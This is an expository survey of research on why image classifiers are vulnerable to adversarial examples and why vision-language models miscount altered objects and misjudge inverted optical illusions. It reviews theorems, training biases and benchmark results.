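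The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes Gilmer and colleagues as showing that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples on the spheres, but the original experiments contradict this. A simpler network suited to the task, trained on an unlimited supply of points, learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When the researchers limited it to a million training points, adversarial examples appeared. The errors came from imperfect learning, and geometry determined how close they were to correctly classified points.

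A network can be fragile without having learned anything. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that several types of convolutional network have adversarial examples when their weights are random. Such a network has no learned priors, so its fragility can't be a side effect of good ones.

### How far apart are real classes?

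If images with different labels are always far apart, a classifier that is both robust and accurate must exist. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in four image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

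| Collection | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Separation is enough because a classifier can give every image the label of the nearest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an image changed by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other, so its label stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. They add that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires an attack at least as large as the distance between the class averages, and that the classes in its model overlap.

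However, the measurements cover only the images in each collection, while the proof requires a gap between all possible images of different classes. In high-dimensional data, almost any two examples are far apart, even when the classes overlap. In a sample of tens of thousands of inputs from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest pair would usually differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attack changes each feature by only 0.06. That sample would pass the same test, although no classifier for the model is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new images. They expect very similar images with different labels to be rare enough not to matter, which is plausible for clear photographs of different objects, but the distances alone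 do not show it.

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. A robust classifier does exist if the classes are concentrated in regions that are far enough apart. Concentration alone is not enough, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. People recognise objects robustly, so Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably concentrated.

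In one example from Pal and colleagues, a class on a sphere lies entirely within 0.1 of a single point, and its density rises without limit toward that point. V is then infinite, so the bound from Shafahi and colleagues places no limit on robustness. A classifier with a flat boundary around the class works well, and a change of 0.01 fools it on only about a tenth of the class. The two theorems are compatible because the one from Shafahi and colleagues concerns spread-out classes, while the one from Pal and colleagues concerns concentrated classes. Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists, and give no general method for finding it.

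Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked for concentration in three collections of real and AI-generated images. In photographs of vegetable seeds at a resolution of 32 × 32, the average class fitted into a box with a volume of roughly e^−2,500, where the space of all possible images has volume 1. The volumes shrank faster than exponentially as resolution increased. There were too few photographs to measure the volumes directly, so the researchers added flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies, which makes the exact figures uncertain. But the classes are so small that the inevitability bound gives a probability below zero for all three collections.

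At higher resolutions, however, a smaller average change per pixel was enough to fool the networks, including those with adversarial training. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this is due to the images or to the networks.

Shafahi and colleagues had already answered that question for one artificial case, handwritten digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that if the size of the attack grows in proportion to the width of the image, the best possible robustness is the same at every resolution. Networks with standard training still became much easier to fool as the digits grew, which they attribute to weak training.

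## What training methods prefer, and how that affects robustness

An accurate and robust classifier existed for Richardson and Weiss's synthetic faces, but the networks did not learn it, probably because of the inductive bias of their training. That bias is also a common explanation for why networks do well on new images. If it causes both accuracy and fragility, and networks can't have the accuracy without the fragility, the errors would still be a result of something useful, even if it isn't a good prior about the world.

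### A preference for small weights

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces training error fastest. Its implicit bias is its tendency to end at certain solutions although nobody has asked for them. Theorists mostly study this in networks with one hidden layer, which compute

N(x) = Σ vⱼ × ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The sign of N(x) is the network's answer, and the correct label y is +1 or −1.

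*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) builds on an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, but their proportions approach those of a solution that meets the first-order conditions for a constrained minimisation problem. The problem is to minimise the sum of squared weights while keeping y × N(x) at least 1 for every training example, where y is the example's label and N(x) is the network's output.

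In a linear model, this preference for small weights keeps the boundary far from the data, which makes the model robust. Vardi and colleagues proved that in a network with a hidden layer, the same preference can lead to a model that isn't robust. In their setting, the training examples have d dimensions and length √d, and lie at nearly right angles to one another. There is a network that only a change of length around √d can fool, but gradient flow leads to one that a much smaller change can fool on every training example. The proof covers only the training examples, and generally requires fewer examples than dimensions.

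*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits for data that form k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. If gradient flow fits a large enough training set, the network is accurate on new inputs, but changing an input by a distance of about √(d/k) fools it. Robust networks exist at every width from k hidden units upward, so a lack of capacity does not explain the fragility. The same small-weight conditions imply both the accuracy and the fragility, so in this setting one bias is responsible for both.

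### Averaging a hundred directions into one

To see how this happens, suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 labeled +1 and 50 labeled −1. Each input is a list of 100 numbers, one per cluster. Without noise, an input from cluster 1 has a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else.

One accurate rule uses two hidden units. The first adds up the 50 numbers for the positive clusters, the second adds up the 50 for the negative clusters, and the rule picks the class with the larger sum. For a member of cluster 1, the sums are 1 and 0. A change with a length of only 0.11 makes the rule give the wrong answer. Lowering each of the positive clusters' numbers by 0.011 and raising each of the negative clusters' numbers by 0.011 changes the sums to 0.45 and 0.55.

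Another accurate rule gives the label of the cluster whose number is the largest of the 100. After the same change, the first number is still 0.989 and no other exceeds 0.011. To fool this rule, an attacker has to move the input halfway to a cluster with the other label, a distance of about 0.71. A ReLU network can approximate this rule fairly closely with one hidden unit per cluster, whose offset keeps its output at 0 for members of other clusters.

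The preference for small weights favours the fragile rule. When the weights are balanced to minimise the total squared weight, the two-unit network has a total of about 28, while a network with one unit per cluster needs 200 even before adding the offsets.

In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier had to average many weak features to be highly accurate. Here each input contains evidence about only one cluster, so the other 99 terms add no evidence and give an attacker 99 more numbers to change. The average is still a non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it. Frei and colleagues also show that the same attack works on every network gradient flow might reach. Attacks can therefore transfer between networks because of a feature that predicts labels well but isn't needed for accuracy.

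### Changing the preference

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, trace the averaging to an early stage of training, when the weights are still tiny and each hidden unit is turning toward the data. With ReLU, every training example that activates a unit pulls on it with about the same strength, so the unit turns toward the average of its class. They replaced ReLU with a polynomial version, in which the output of a unit is

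ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. When p is 3, the pull is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the unit and the example. An example with a cosine of 0.6 then pulls four times as hard as one with a cosine of 0.3, and the unit tends to settle on a single cluster.

At first this account was partly conjecture. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the part about ReLU in a similar setting in *Feature Averaging*. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that with p above 2, gradient flow finds a classifier that resists almost any change shorter than 0.71, the limit for any classifier on these data. They also showed that the Bayes-optimal classifier is nearly as robust as possible, because it picks the nearest cluster. In their experiments, neither making the ReLU network deeper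 nor switching to tanh, another common activation function, improved robustness.

Networks trained on clustered data can therefore generalise without being fragile. The bias of ReLU training produces both accuracy and fragility, but a slightly different bias produces accuracy without the fragility. Premise 3 fails here for the same reason as on the synthetic faces, except that we also know from theory which step in training goes wrong.

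It is less clear how much of this carries over to photographs. The proof by Li and colleagues assumes that the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, but they also saw the same averaging in an experiment with 10 clusters and 3,072 dimensions. The 2025 proof by Min and Vidal assumes starting weights better spread out than random ones usually are, though random weights also worked in their tests.

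The evidence from real images is encouraging but limited. Min and Vidal trained small networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, so that each class contained five natural clusters. Higher values of p made the networks more robust and even slightly more accurate on ordinary digits. The same happened when they used a pretrained network to turn photographs of 256 kinds of object into features, then grouped the kinds arbitrarily into 10 classes. Pretrained networks may be a good place to look for such clusters. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to derive formal guarantees of robustness from approximate clusters in these networks.

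More detailed labels can also prevent averaging. Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one network on the two group labels and another on the original ten. When both had to choose between the two groups, the network trained on ten labels resisted attacks better. In their theoretical setting, fragile networks that fit the detailed labels perfectly also exist, but gradient descent finds a robust one, so its implicit bias isn't always harmful. However, standard CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels and are still very fragile, so averaging across those classes cannot be the main cause. Averaging could still happen among smaller groups within a class, such as different views of a dog.

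### When the simplest feature wins

To tell swans from bears, a classifier could rely on colour, which works except for polar bears, or on shape, which takes a more complicated rule but almost always works. Training tends to find the simpler rule, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of that feature.

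One study used datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all the complex features made no difference to their answers, even when there were 249 of them. In an image version, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image classifiers learned only the digits, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had to rely on the photographs. A single small change that fooled one of these classifiers across the dataset was almost entirely confined to the digit.

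In both Shah and colleagues' example and the cluster example, training settles on something close to a flat boundary, and a more complicated boundary would be more robust. The robust classifier averages all the features in the first example but not in the second, because the inputs differ. Shah and colleagues put every feature into every input, so an attacker has to alter many features at once to defeat the average. In the cluster example, each input contains only one useful number.

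Simplicity bias can also reduce ordinary accuracy. When Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it was right only 95% of the time, networks still relied on it and scored 94% to 95%. They could have scored 100% by using the complex features, as networks trained on those features alone did. A bias that lowers both accuracy and robustness is a poor match for the data. But Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to expose the bias, and Teney and colleagues found that the usual bias is close to ideal for accuracy on ordinary image classification. Adversarial training made Shah and colleagues' networks somewhat more robust, but they still did not use the complex features.

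A learner can also be fragile because it has seen too few examples. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a linear model whose inputs contain one informative measurement among many irrelevant ones. Suppose the informative measurement has a variance of 1,000, and each of 50,000 irrelevant ones has a variance of 1. After one labelled example and the best possible training step, the model's average squared error is about 0.05, compared with 1 for always answering 0. But its weights contain a trace of that example's irrelevant measurements. Consider a change to the irrelevant measurements with a length of 5, about 2% of the length of a typical input. A random change of this size typically moves the prediction by about 0.005, while one along the trace moves it by about 1.06.

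The trace contributes nothing to accuracy, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. With a hundred examples, the same attack moves the best such model's prediction by only about 0.11. A model can therefore reach low average error well before it becomes robust. This can't explain why the networks trained on synthetic faces remained fragile after a million images.

### A missing expectation about images

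A standard classifier learns how probable each label is for a given image. Its training doesn't require it to learn which images are likely to occur, so it may label random noise "cat" with high confidence. On this view, the network lacks a good prior over images.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure what is missing. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all images that the network assigns to the class with probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the probability of the class, keeping every pixel value within the valid range, until the probability passes 0.9.

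They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One measure, the participation ratio, is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the samples in one of the main directions in which they vary. If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1. Another measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower limit when the true dimension is high. For one CIFAR-10 class, where the highest possible dimension is 3,072, the averages were as follows.

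| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images a standard network accepts | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images the most robust networks accept | about 250 | at least 150 |

Salvatore and colleagues contrast the 3,060 dimensions with about 20 for natural images. Those figures come from different measures, but the gap is still very large when the same measure is used for both. The researchers infer that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the space of possible images, so every image is close to one that the network would confidently call a cat.

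A control shows that the size of these sets does not depend on the variety of the things they represent. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text. For prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", the matching images had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of 150,528 pixel values. The ratio was about the same for a string of random letters. In both cases, the samples looked like noise to people.

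### Why the correlation leaves the cause open

The researchers predicted that more robust networks would have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions. This clearly held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to above 70%. The manifolds were also further from random noise in the more robust networks. A few samples from the manifolds were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, but only in the most robust networks and only for the classes with the fewest dimensions.

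Part of this correlation may be built into the method. Pure noise has a participation ratio close to the maximum because its pixels vary independently. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the search ends with a sample that is still nearly pure noise. A more robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the original noise. A fragile network will therefore tend to have a high measured dimension, whatever made it fragile.

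Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes networks robust directly and lowers the dimension as a side effect. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension, so the comparison cannot show whether reducing it would make a network robust. An experiment could test this by training a network to reject noise, without using adversarial images, and then attacking it.

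The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because people would recognise dogs in many images that aren't natural photographs, such as a photograph with added speckle. People don't see cats in pure noise, but the true gap between people and networks is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

The geometric argument also has a gap. In a simplified model by Salvatore and colleagues, the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows to fill all the dimensions. But an attack that changes every pixel value by 8 levels out of 255 covers a squared distance of only about 3, so in this model high dimension alone does not bring the set nearly close enough to explain adversarial examples.

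### Classifiers built from image generators

Generative classifiers offer a more direct test because they model what images look like. For each label, they estimate how probable the image would be if that label were correct, then apply Bayes' rule. If fragile networks fail because they lack a prior over images, generative classifiers should be robust.

Theory only partly supports the idea that a good model of images makes a classifier robust. When a generative classifier compares two labels, the overall probability of the image cancels out, so how unusual the image is doesn't affect which label wins. Richardson and Weiss's optimal classifiers were generative, and some were fragile because one class's distribution was much thinner than the other's. A good model of images therefore isn't enough unless the classifier can also decline to label an unlikely image or correct it first.

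Experiments with generative classifiers have had mixed results. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Ethan Fetaya and colleagues trained classifiers that were robust on handwritten digits but not at all robust on CIFAR-10. Later results with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, were much better. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Huanran Chen and colleagues first adjust the input to make it more probable as an image, then compare the labels. They reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value, without adversarial training. The first step uses knowledge of which images are probable, which cancels out in a plain comparison of labels, so this result supports the diagnosis of a missing prior. It still calls for some caution, because such classifiers are slow and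 hard to attack thoroughly, and Min and Vidal note that many earlier defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

Generative classifiers resemble people in other ways. Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos tested several in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. When an object's shape and surface texture suggested different labels, the classifier based on Google's image generator Imagen followed the shape 99% of the time, as people usually do. The models also responded to some illusions much as people do. They could reconstruct the well-known duck-rabbit drawing as a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. Neither reading is an error, so the result shows only that the models find the same two interpretations as people.

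If both kinds of result hold up, they count against premise 3. A model with better expectations about images would then interpret them more as people do and make fewer adversarial errors.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

Another proposal is that adversarial vulnerability comes from limited capacity. A network may need to represent more features than it has dimensions, so it stores them in directions that partly overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works well when only a few features are present at once, because the interference between them stays small. But an attacker can make many small interferences add up. If 900 other features each leak a tenth of their strength into the reading for "cat", changing each of them by 0.01 moves that reading by 0.9, although the whole change has a length of only 0.3.

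In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nelson Elhage and colleagues found that very small networks became much easier to fool as they began packing features together. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis found that changing the amount of packing in small networks changed their robustness, and that changing their robustness also changed the packing. For a full-sized image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training affects the packing, so it remains uncertain whether packing makes such networks fragile.

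This account does involve an expectation that few features will appear at once, which is why a network can pack them together. But a network with enough dimensions could build in the same expectation and still keep its features apart, so the errors would result from limited capacity, like the illusions that efficient coding explains in people. Packing also cannot be the whole explanation. Min and Vidal gave a ReLU network 2,000 hidden units to represent 10 clusters, and it still averaged the clusters.

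## When models that read images answer from expectation

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, tend to say "four" when asked to count the legs of a clearly pictured five-legged dog. That answer would be right for nearly every other dog, whereas the label "ostrich" would be wrong for most photographs. Of the errors that premise 3 covers, mistakes like this look most like the effect of a prior. For the premise to hold, they must also be the best guesses available.

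### How much evidence a fifth leg needs

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds:

odds of five legs, given the picture = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the picture would be if the dog had five legs than if it had four. Suppose the odds before looking are a million to one against five. If the picture is dim and the extra leg might be a shadow, the ratio could be 1,000. The odds are then still 1,000 to one against five, so "four" is the best answer, and an observer with a good prior will be wrong in the rare case where the dog really has five legs. If the picture is sharp and every leg is visible, the ratio could be a billion. The odds are then 1,000 to one in favour of five, and an observer who still answers "four" is giving the evidence too little weight.

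But a million to one may be the wrong prior, because the prior should describe the pictures people send to a model, not dogs in general. Image editors can add a leg in seconds, and someone who asks how many legs a dog has may well have a reason to ask. If one in a thousand pictures sent with that question shows an extra leg, a ratio of 1,000 is enough to make the two answers about equally likely.

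The ratio also depends on how much of the evidence in the pictures affects the model's answer, as well as on how good that evidence is. People have only noisy measurements of speed, and a model might likewise extract only a vague impression of the legs, in which case it would be right to say "four".

### Counting what is usually there

The five-legged dogs that Vo and colleagues used belong to a larger test called VLMBias, which also covers logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions, and grids of dots or tally marks. Most of its pictures are counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing with one feature changed. The five models, all from the first half of 2025, correctly answered every question about unaltered versions of the familiar subjects. On the test pictures their mean accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had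 predicted. The optical illusions raised the mean, because those questions allowed only "yes" or "no" and the models got about half of them right, as they would have by guessing. On the other six kinds of picture the models averaged about 11%.

Some expectations came from the image itself rather than from memory. The researchers invented the grids, so no model could have known them from training. One cell in each grid broke the pattern, and 43% of the models' counts for that cell matched the number the surrounding cells implied.

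Removing the backgrounds raised mean accuracy by 21 points, to 38%, and cut the share of expected wrong answers to 35%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the backgrounds prompt models to rely on prior knowledge. But removing them also makes an animal's legs easier to find, so a weaker expectation may explain only part of the gain.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and one with an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on the unusual pictures by only 4.3 points on average. The parts left sharp were often enough to identify the subject, so this gain probably understates the effect of recognising it.

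Without the blurring, average accuracy across the 16 models fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on unusual ones, and in 77% of the errors on unusual pictures, the models gave the usual count. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, respectively. Those scores are based on the majority answer from 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes, but they leave little doubt that the pictures contain strong evidence of the correct count.

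Models also gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (about two thirds of pictures) than when parts were added (22% to 36%). Some of this difference may be sound inference. An ordinary dog in a photograph often shows only three legs because another leg hides the fourth, but it never shows five. Three visible legs are therefore weak evidence that a dog has only three. The researchers checked that the altered region was fully visible, but a model cannot assume this.

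*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) reported similar falls for pictures of objects, clothing and brain scans. Its prompts drew attention to the usual fact before asking about the picture, which makes the test harder. Adding cropped or enlarged views of the relevant region helped the two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it had little effect on several open models or made their results worse.

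| Source | Who answered, and when | Ordinary pictures | Counterfactual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Mean of five models, 2025 | 100% | 17.1% |
| Vo and colleagues | GPT-5, 2025 | not reported | 30.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5, July 2026 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, July 2026 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Mean of 16 models, 2026 | 91.6% | 49.5% |
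| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, 2026 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People, 2026 | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The tests differ too much for their scores to show a trend over time. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, also had to answer without extended reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 3.8 points in four open models.

On VLMBias, GPT-5 counted chess pieces correctly 84.7% of the time but animals' legs only 4.8% of the time. Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to count, scored 74.4% on the legs. A small model can therefore usually count the legs from these pictures, so GPT-5's errors are hard to explain as best guesses from weak evidence.

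It is less clear whether stronger models depend more on expectation. Vo and colleagues found that in two families of open models, the larger version gave the expected wrong answer more often than the smaller one. Alzahrani and colleagues tested newer models and found the opposite in every open family except Gemma 3.

### Whether the evidence reaches the answer

Vo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, answers "four" because its image-processing stage fails to detect the fifth leg. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. From the output of the image-processing stage, the probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy. At the last layer of the language model, its accuracy was still 89.1%. But the full model scored 49.7%, and it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

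This seems to show that the model overrules evidence it has already extracted, but the odds calculation is a reason for caution. A probe that is right 95% of the time on an even mix typically gives a likelihood ratio of only about 20. "Four" is still the better guess if the prior odds in its favor are a million to one, or even a thousand to one. The probe may also have relied on traces left by the software that added the legs.

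Expectation was not the only problem. On pictures of four or five plain rectangles, about which nobody has a strong expectation, the probe reached 99.4% and the full model only 65.5%.

A better test is to tell the model that the picture is unusual. That removes most of the prior odds against five, so an observer with even moderately good evidence should get the count right. Vo and colleagues gave two models worked examples of normal and abnormal animals, along with a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, so it must have had good evidence that it hadn't been using. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the share of expected wrong answers fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Most of its new answers were other wrong numbers, so its strong expectations had been hiding poor counting.

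*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested worked examples on a wider range of questions, covering number, colour, shape, direction and position. Sixteen examples raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy by 27.2 points on counterfactual pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The researchers balanced the examples between ordinary and counterfactual pictures where they could. The examples therefore also gave the model evidence that counterfactual pictures were common, and a good observer would change its answers for that reason alone.

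The results for individual tasks help to show which errors a good prior requires. For colour, the examples raised the same model's accuracy by 18.9 points on counterfactual pictures and 2.3 on ordinary ones. The model would therefore be more accurate with the examples however rare odd-coloured animals were, so a good prior did not require its original errors. For counting, the examples raised accuracy by 29.4 points on counterfactual pictures but lowered it by 6.3 on ordinary ones, so they improve average accuracy only if more than about 18% of the pictures are counterfactual. We would expect this difference if the evidence is unmistakable for colour but uncertain for number. The gains were also smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. With 8 to 16 plain shapes, which involve no expectation about animals, examples did not reliably help.

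Wang and colleagues also identified the parts of a model's internal image representation that corresponded to the subject's identity, such as "peacock", and hid them while the model answered. Without any examples, this raised the counting accuracy of the open model Gemma 4 31B from 40.9% to 58.8%, a larger gain than from hiding the same number of parts at random. About 44% of the pictures in the original set were counterfactual, and an observer who knew this and weighed all the information correctly could not have become more accurate by losing some of it.

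Alzahrani and colleagues instead increased the attention that models gave to the counted parts. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, even though they chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Some of the neglected evidence is therefore recoverable, but too little attention to the counted parts explains only a small part of the failure.

### Comparing the weights with those of an ideal observer

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested whether models combine evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They paired images with passages that supported a different answer, such as a photograph of a blue sky with a description of a grey one. They weakened the images by blurring them and the passages by replacing words at random. For each question, they measured the odds a model gave one answer over the other with no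 evidence, with the passage alone, with the image alone, and with both.

If the passage and the image are independent evidence, an ideal observer multiplies:

combined odds = prior odds × text ratio × image ratio

Barua and colleagues compared this with a rule that raises each ratio to a power of its own. A power of 1 gives the evidence its full weight, and a lower power gives it less. Suppose the passage alone favours grey by 9 to 1, the image alone favours blue by 3 to 1, and the prior odds are even. The ideal observer then favours grey by 3 to 1. An observer that gives the passage a power of one half and the image a power of 1 is undecided, because the square root of 9 is 3, which equals the image's ratio for blue.

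Across four small open models, the ideal rule explained 48% to 72% of the variation in the answers, and the rule with adjustable powers explained 69% to 86%. A rule that followed only the more confident source did worse than either. The models therefore combine their sources and give more weight to the more reliable one, but their own confidence does not justify the weights they use. Letting the weight of the prior vary as well hardly improved the predictions, which suggests that the models were mainly misweighting the evidence. The ideal rule assumes that a model's confidence in each source is accurate, so a model could follow it and still be badly wrong about the world.

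The formula shows how a model might miscount a dog's legs, although these questions did not involve familiar objects with altered features. If the model raised the evidence from the image to the power of one half, evidence of a billion to one against "four" would count as only about 32,000 to one. With prior odds of a million to one in favour of "four", the model would still favour that answer by about 32 to one.

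*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) extends the earlier tests by Ma, Wang and Fountas to cases where an image conflicts with an expectation carried by language. In five of the six models tested, the expectation had more influence when the colour in the image was harder to make out, as a sound prior should. But even with the clearest images, the expectation still shifted answers by 6% to 12%, when it should have made almost no difference.

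### Famous illusions with the answer reversed

Optical illusions provide another way to test whether a model perceives an image or recalls the answer, because the correct answer to a famous illusion is well known. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A model can answer "the same size" by comparing the circles or by recognising the figure and recalling the answer.

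In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues built a test called VI-Probe to distinguish these. They took 27 classic illusions and altered each one so that the correct answer flipped, for example by making the circles unequal. They also made control images of both versions without the elements that cause the illusion. A model scored only if it answered both "are they the same?" and "are they different?" correctly. The table shows scores, published in January 2026, for four of the 15 models.

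| Model | Original illusion | Inverted illusion | Original control | Inverted control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 points when the illusion was inverted and by 44 points when the control was inverted. So about half of the fall also occurs when there is no illusion to recognise, which suggests that the model often misses differences in size, shade or angle. The rest depends on recognising the illusion. An observer weighing evidence should change its answer at some point as the difference grows, but GPT-5 scored no more than 5% on inverted illusions at any strength of alteration, while people reliably noticed the stronger alterations.

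Sun and colleagues conclude that the cause differs between model families. They attribute GPT-5's errors to memory that overrides the image. They think memory and perception compete in Claude Opus 4.1, which lost about as much on the controls as on the illusions. The Qwen2.5 models appear to process the images poorly in the first place. The first three models in the table all average about 48% on illusions, so the average alone would make them look alike.

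On illusions of size, telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on inverted images by 64 points and lowered it on the originals by 84. A model that could tell from an image whether two circles were equal would lose nothing by relying on the image, so this may not be the trade-off that premise 4 predicts, though it looks like it. Three smaller Qwen models improved on both kinds of image, though from a much lower starting point. GPT-5 may simply have switched from one habitual answer to another. It may also have interpreted the instruction to judge by "direct visual perception" as a request to say how the circles look, and in the original illusion they do look different.

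### Illusions reported where there are none

In 2024 Tomer Ullman reported that vision-language models find illusions in pictures that only resemble illusions. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, followed this up by asking models separately how a figure is and how it appears. They used genuine illusions and fake ones, such as a figure in which the circle that looks larger really is larger.

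On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people. But on fake versions of the illusions it had got right, it answered both correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 0% for Claude 3.5 and 100% for people. The models mostly gave the same pair of answers to the genuine and fake illusions, so their correct answers to the genuine ones probably came from recall.

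In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) let models from Google's Gemini Flash family draw on the image before answering. To check whether a line was straight, a model would usually draw a perfectly straight reference line in the right place. The original line visibly curved away from it, yet the model often reported that the original was straight. Wang and Wang suspect that training data contain almost no altered illusions, so models give the well-known answer for anything that resembles a famous illusion. That expectation may be accurate for the pictures people usually post, but the reference line is evidence that should overturn it.

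Another of their examples is less convincing. A tool measured two greys that differed by one level out of 255, and a model called them effectively the same. Wang and Wang count this as a failure to draw the right conclusion, but they also report that image compression can shift colours by several levels. An observer who knew that would be right to ignore a difference of one level.

### How a picture is and how it looks

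Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, in October 2026. Watanabe showed them 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and asked about each in eight ways. The questions range from one that includes a false statement, through neutral wording and a request for the physical fact, to one that states the true answer and then asks how the picture looks. The models gave 460,800 answers across runs with extended thinking on and off.

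When Watanabe asked for the physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. When Watanabe asked how the picture looked, illusion answers became common. Like people's illusions, they persisted after the models were told the truth, making up 71% to 89% of answers depending on the model and setting.

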